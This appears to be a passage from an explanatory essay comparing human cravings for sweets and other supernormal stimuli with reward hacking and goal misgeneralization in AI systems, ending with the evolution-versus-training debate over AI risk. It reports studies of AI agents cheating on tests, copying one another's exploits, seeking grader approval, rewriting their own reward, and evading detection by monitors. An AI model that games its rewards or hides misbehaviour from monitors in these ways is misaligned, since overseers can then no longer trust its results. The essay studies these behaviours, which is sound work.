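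That is a fair warning about AI, but it gives no reason to call contraception a human failure. Sweets are different because many people who overeat them object to it themselves. They complain that taste has led them to damage their health, not that they will pass on fewer genes. So in the case of overeating, the eater, rather than natural selection, is the closest counterpart to the disappointed designer.

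### Who makes the exaggerated cue?

Most people who eat ice cream are responding to a recipe that a company developed. In this respect, ice cream resembles an adversarial example, an input that someone has built to make an AI system go wrong. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, and an image classifier labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The researchers, rather than the classifier, had found the input that it handled badly, so the classifier was not gaming its objective.

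Reward hacking, however, also involves something that gets fooled. In the claw experiment, the human judges relied on a picture, and the training process found a movement that made the picture misleading. The food company therefore corresponds to the training process, which searches for whatever scores well, and the eater's taste to the judges' approval. Flattering chatbots fit this version of the comparison best, because the reward that training exploits is a human preference.

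Under this matching, commercial food can be a close analogue of reward hacking, with the eater in the role of the reward rather than the agent. The matching fits the mayfly less well, because nobody designed asphalt to attract insects. It also leaves out people who exaggerate cues for themselves, such as a cook who keeps adding sugar to a family recipe.

AI systems can copy exploits from one another, much as people copy recipes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that could see one another's work. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Like a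 person eating food made from someone else's recipe, an agent in such a network often uses an exploit that another agent found.

### Revising the reward, or refusing it

A designer who discovers a bad reward can change it within days or weeks. Natural selection has no designer to review the results, and a favored gene variant takes thousands of years to spread. Fast revision seems to help. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had declined over successive models, and it suspected that better training environments were the cause.

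But the company also said that its checks before release had not shown how serious the problem was. A designer can correct only the flaws that someone has noticed, and the revised reward is still a proxy. Ngo and colleagues note that penalizing detected misbehavior may encourage misbehavior that goes undetected. Suppose a system cheats in 100 runs out of 1,000 and a monitor detects 80 of them. If training removes only the detectable cheating, the measured rate falls from 8% to zero, but the true rate is still 2%.

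People cannot rewrite the genes that give them a taste for sugar, but they can limit the harm by taxing soft drinks, keeping sweets out of the house or taking a drug such as semaglutide, which reduces appetite. Even so, AI developers can correct a faulty reward far faster than natural selection can change an evolved one, and this is the strongest reason to expect that they can do better than selection did.

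Someone who understands why a cake is so tempting can decline it, whereas a gull has no comparable way to reconsider a giant egg. An AI system may be closer to the person, because one can tell it not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested such instructions with 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four models.

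Awareness alone does not guarantee restraint. AISI found that a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When asked later, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Dieters also eat cake they have just resolved to refuse. The ability to refuse separates people from gulls much more clearly than from current AI systems, although a dieter's rule protects their own health, while the models' rule was set by someone else.

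### Are sweets a case of goal misgeneralization?

An AI system can also go wrong when its reward was good. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that fits its training and competently pursues it in situations where it no longer fits. Ngo and colleagues describe a simple game from 2022 in which agents earned rewards for opening boxes with keys, using one key per box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agents kept collecting keys they could not use.

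This differs from reward hacking because the unwanted behavior does not earn the original reward. Collecting spare keys earned the agents nothing, so the fault was in the goal they had learned, not in the reward. The claw's trick earned full approval, so in that case the reward was at fault.

How well the comparison fits sweets depends on what counts as the reward. If the reward is the pleasure of sweetness, eating candy resembles reward hacking, because candy always provides that pleasure. If the reward is reproductive success, eating candy no longer reliably leads to it. The case then resembles goal misgeneralization, because a taste that suited the ancestral environment is operating in a new one.

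The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the second reading in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that each person learns from birth, so ancestral and modern humans are separate "training runs" in different environments, rather than one system trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. On this view, a child who grows up with candy learns to like it because it is rewarding now. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between systems whose training ends before people use them and continual learners such as humans, who keep acquiring goals while they act on them.

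Pope's argument is convincing for learned tastes, and it makes reward hacking the better description of a candy habit. It is less convincing for responses that need little learning. A mayfly lays its eggs on asphalt because it follows a rule that evolved around water, not because it has learned that asphalt is rewarding. The agents applied their rule to spare keys in much the same way.

Goal misgeneralization can also happen within a single lifetime. A monkey that learned to follow a path to a fruit tree might keep taking the path after the tree died. The sweet taste was a good reward throughout, and the habit would fade as the trips went unrewarded. A candy habit doesn't fade this way, because candy keeps tasting sweet.

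### Does a learner come to want its reward?

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that an AI system trained on reward need not want reward, just as a person shaped by pleasure need not want pleasure. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came before it. If a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its tendencies to recognize trash, pick it up and carry it, and the robot can learn all of this without thinking about reward.

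Suppose the robot later finds a button that delivers the reward directly. Pressing it would reinforce pressing, but the robot's existing tendencies all concern trash, so they don't lead it to press the button in the first place. Many people would similarly refuse a drug that promised overwhelming pleasure, because they care about their friends or their dogs and expect that the drug would make them stop caring. Turner's argument parallels Tooby and Cosmides's point about fitness, since both hold that selecting for a result doesn't by itself produce a creature that wants it.

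Critics disagree about how widely the argument applies. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning methods. Turner has since accepted part of the criticism. Language models are trained on text about reward before anyone rewards them, so they may already reason about reward, and later training could strengthen that reasoning. Turner still distinguishes a system that writes fake solutions to pass tests from one that pursues the reward signal for its own sake.

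Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models act on what they think their grader rewards. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style, *f*, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The measure was

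$$\text{grader gap} = r_1 - r_2$$

where *r*<sub>1</sub> is how often the first copy used style *f*, relative to the opposite style, and *r*<sub>2</sub> is the same figure for the second copy. If the first copy used *f* 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favor. Disagreement between the authorities matters because a model might otherwise adopt the style simply to please the user.

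The gap tended to grow across successive versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training on reward, before any safety training. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. One late version of a model was instructed to produce a random odd number but answered 4 after reading a stray note about a grader that favored even numbers. In a separate check, a model that other researchers had trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points on one style, compared with 33 for the original model.

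These results weaken the expectation that models will not seek reward, at least for models that already know what reward is. They do not show that the models value approval for itself, since a model could also seek it as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues' measure does not separate the two. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish seeking reward from hacking it. A model may skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without reasoning about the grader, and a model that seeks only the grader's approval may behave well whenever good behavior scores best.

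The distinction is also useful when applied to people. A child who likes candy wants candy, but an adult who chooses a diet drink to get sweetness without sugar is knowingly pursuing something closer to the reward itself, often for good reasons.

### Exaggerating a cue and tampering with the signal

A banded rod, a chocolate bar and a flattering answer all produce a response in the normal way, through what the animal or judge perceives. Drugs and electrodes act at a later stage of the process. Cocaine keeps dopamine active between brain cells for longer than usual, whatever the person has just seen or eaten. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain pressed a lever hundreds of times an hour for brief pulses of current.

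| Point of attack | In animals | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge perceives | A giant egg, candy | The claw in front of the camera, flattery |
| The reward signal | Cocaine, an electrode | A program that overwrites its own score |

The difference matters because a cue that works through the senses is still subject to later checks. A mouse's gut can detect that a sweetener was not sugar, a full stomach makes food less appealing, and repeated images become dull. An electrode in the brain bypasses most of these checks. In a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, rats that had only a short time each day to press levers for either food or brain stimulation neglected food to the point of starvation.

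Popular accounts that compare junk food to cocaine obscure this distinction, because food acts as a cue, even though it can be hard to resist.

Direct tampering also seems to be much rarer in AI systems than other kinds of reward hacking, though the evidence is limited. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for increasingly serious kinds of gaming and then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. That model is now old, and agents that can edit files and tests have more opportunities to tamper. Rewriting a test falls between the two rows of the table, since it alters the instrument that produces the score but not the score itself.

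### Evolution as an analogy for training

The comparison matters most in an argument about whether advanced AI will share human goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, match the parts of the comparison differently from the way they are matched above.

| In evolution | Matching used so far | Yudkowsky and Soares's matching |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The designer | The training process |
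| Fitness | What the designer wants | What training rewards |
| Evolved tastes and desires | The reward | The AI system's own goals |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and that this produced people who like certain tastes. Once people had the technology, they made ice cream, which no ancestor had eaten, and then calorie-free sucralose. Someone who knew only what selection favored could not have predicted either one. Training an AI system to be helpful may likewise give it goals that only coincided with helpfulness during training. A much more powerful system could then pursue those goals in ways nobody foresaw, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be human extinction.

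Pope mainly objects that selection and training act on different things. By Pope's rough estimate, a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Selection makes one small change in that time, and most of what each animal learned is lost when it dies. Selection could therefore shape only the learning process and its rewards. AI developers use gradient descent, which acts directly on whatever makes the decisions by repeatedly adjusting a system's internal connections to improve its results.

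In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have attached a desire to it. Modern AI systems, by contrast, encounter human values throughout their training. Pope answers the ice cream example by arguing that people like ice cream because it triggers a reward, so developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions.

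Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence about AI. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because its owners used landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers have nothing to learn from that case. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that requiring an identical mechanism would rule out most arguments from past cases, since the mechanism is rarely identical.

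Pope is right about the mechanism, but not all the differences between evolution and training favor safety. Gradient descent acts directly on decisions, guided by a reward, so if the reward favors a trick, training can instill it more efficiently than natural selection could have. Having the right concept is also not enough, since some models recognized that they were cheating and went ahead. Developers would gladly stop rewarding bad actions, but Pope acknowledges that they often don't know exactly what a learned reward favors. Cheating rates in 2026 suggest that it is still difficult to avoid rewarding bad actions.

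*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no predictions that data could refute. Their food examples are also less surprising than their argument needs. Human milk already combines fat with sugar, so a liking for sweetened cream is hardly strange, and someone who knew that people enjoy sugar and fat could have guessed that they would concentrate both. Sucralose has not replaced sugar, and many people choose it to protect their health. The defenders' best answer is that a rough guess is not enough when the details matter. Someone who knew only that people like sweetness could not have predicted whether they would plant orchards or develop diabetes.

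Evolution therefore gives one clear example of a process whose products came to want something other than what it selected for, which shows that such an outcome is possible. But the example is weak evidence of how likely the outcome is under gradient descent. Experiments on AI systems during training, such as Højmark and colleagues' work with o3, are better evidence of that.
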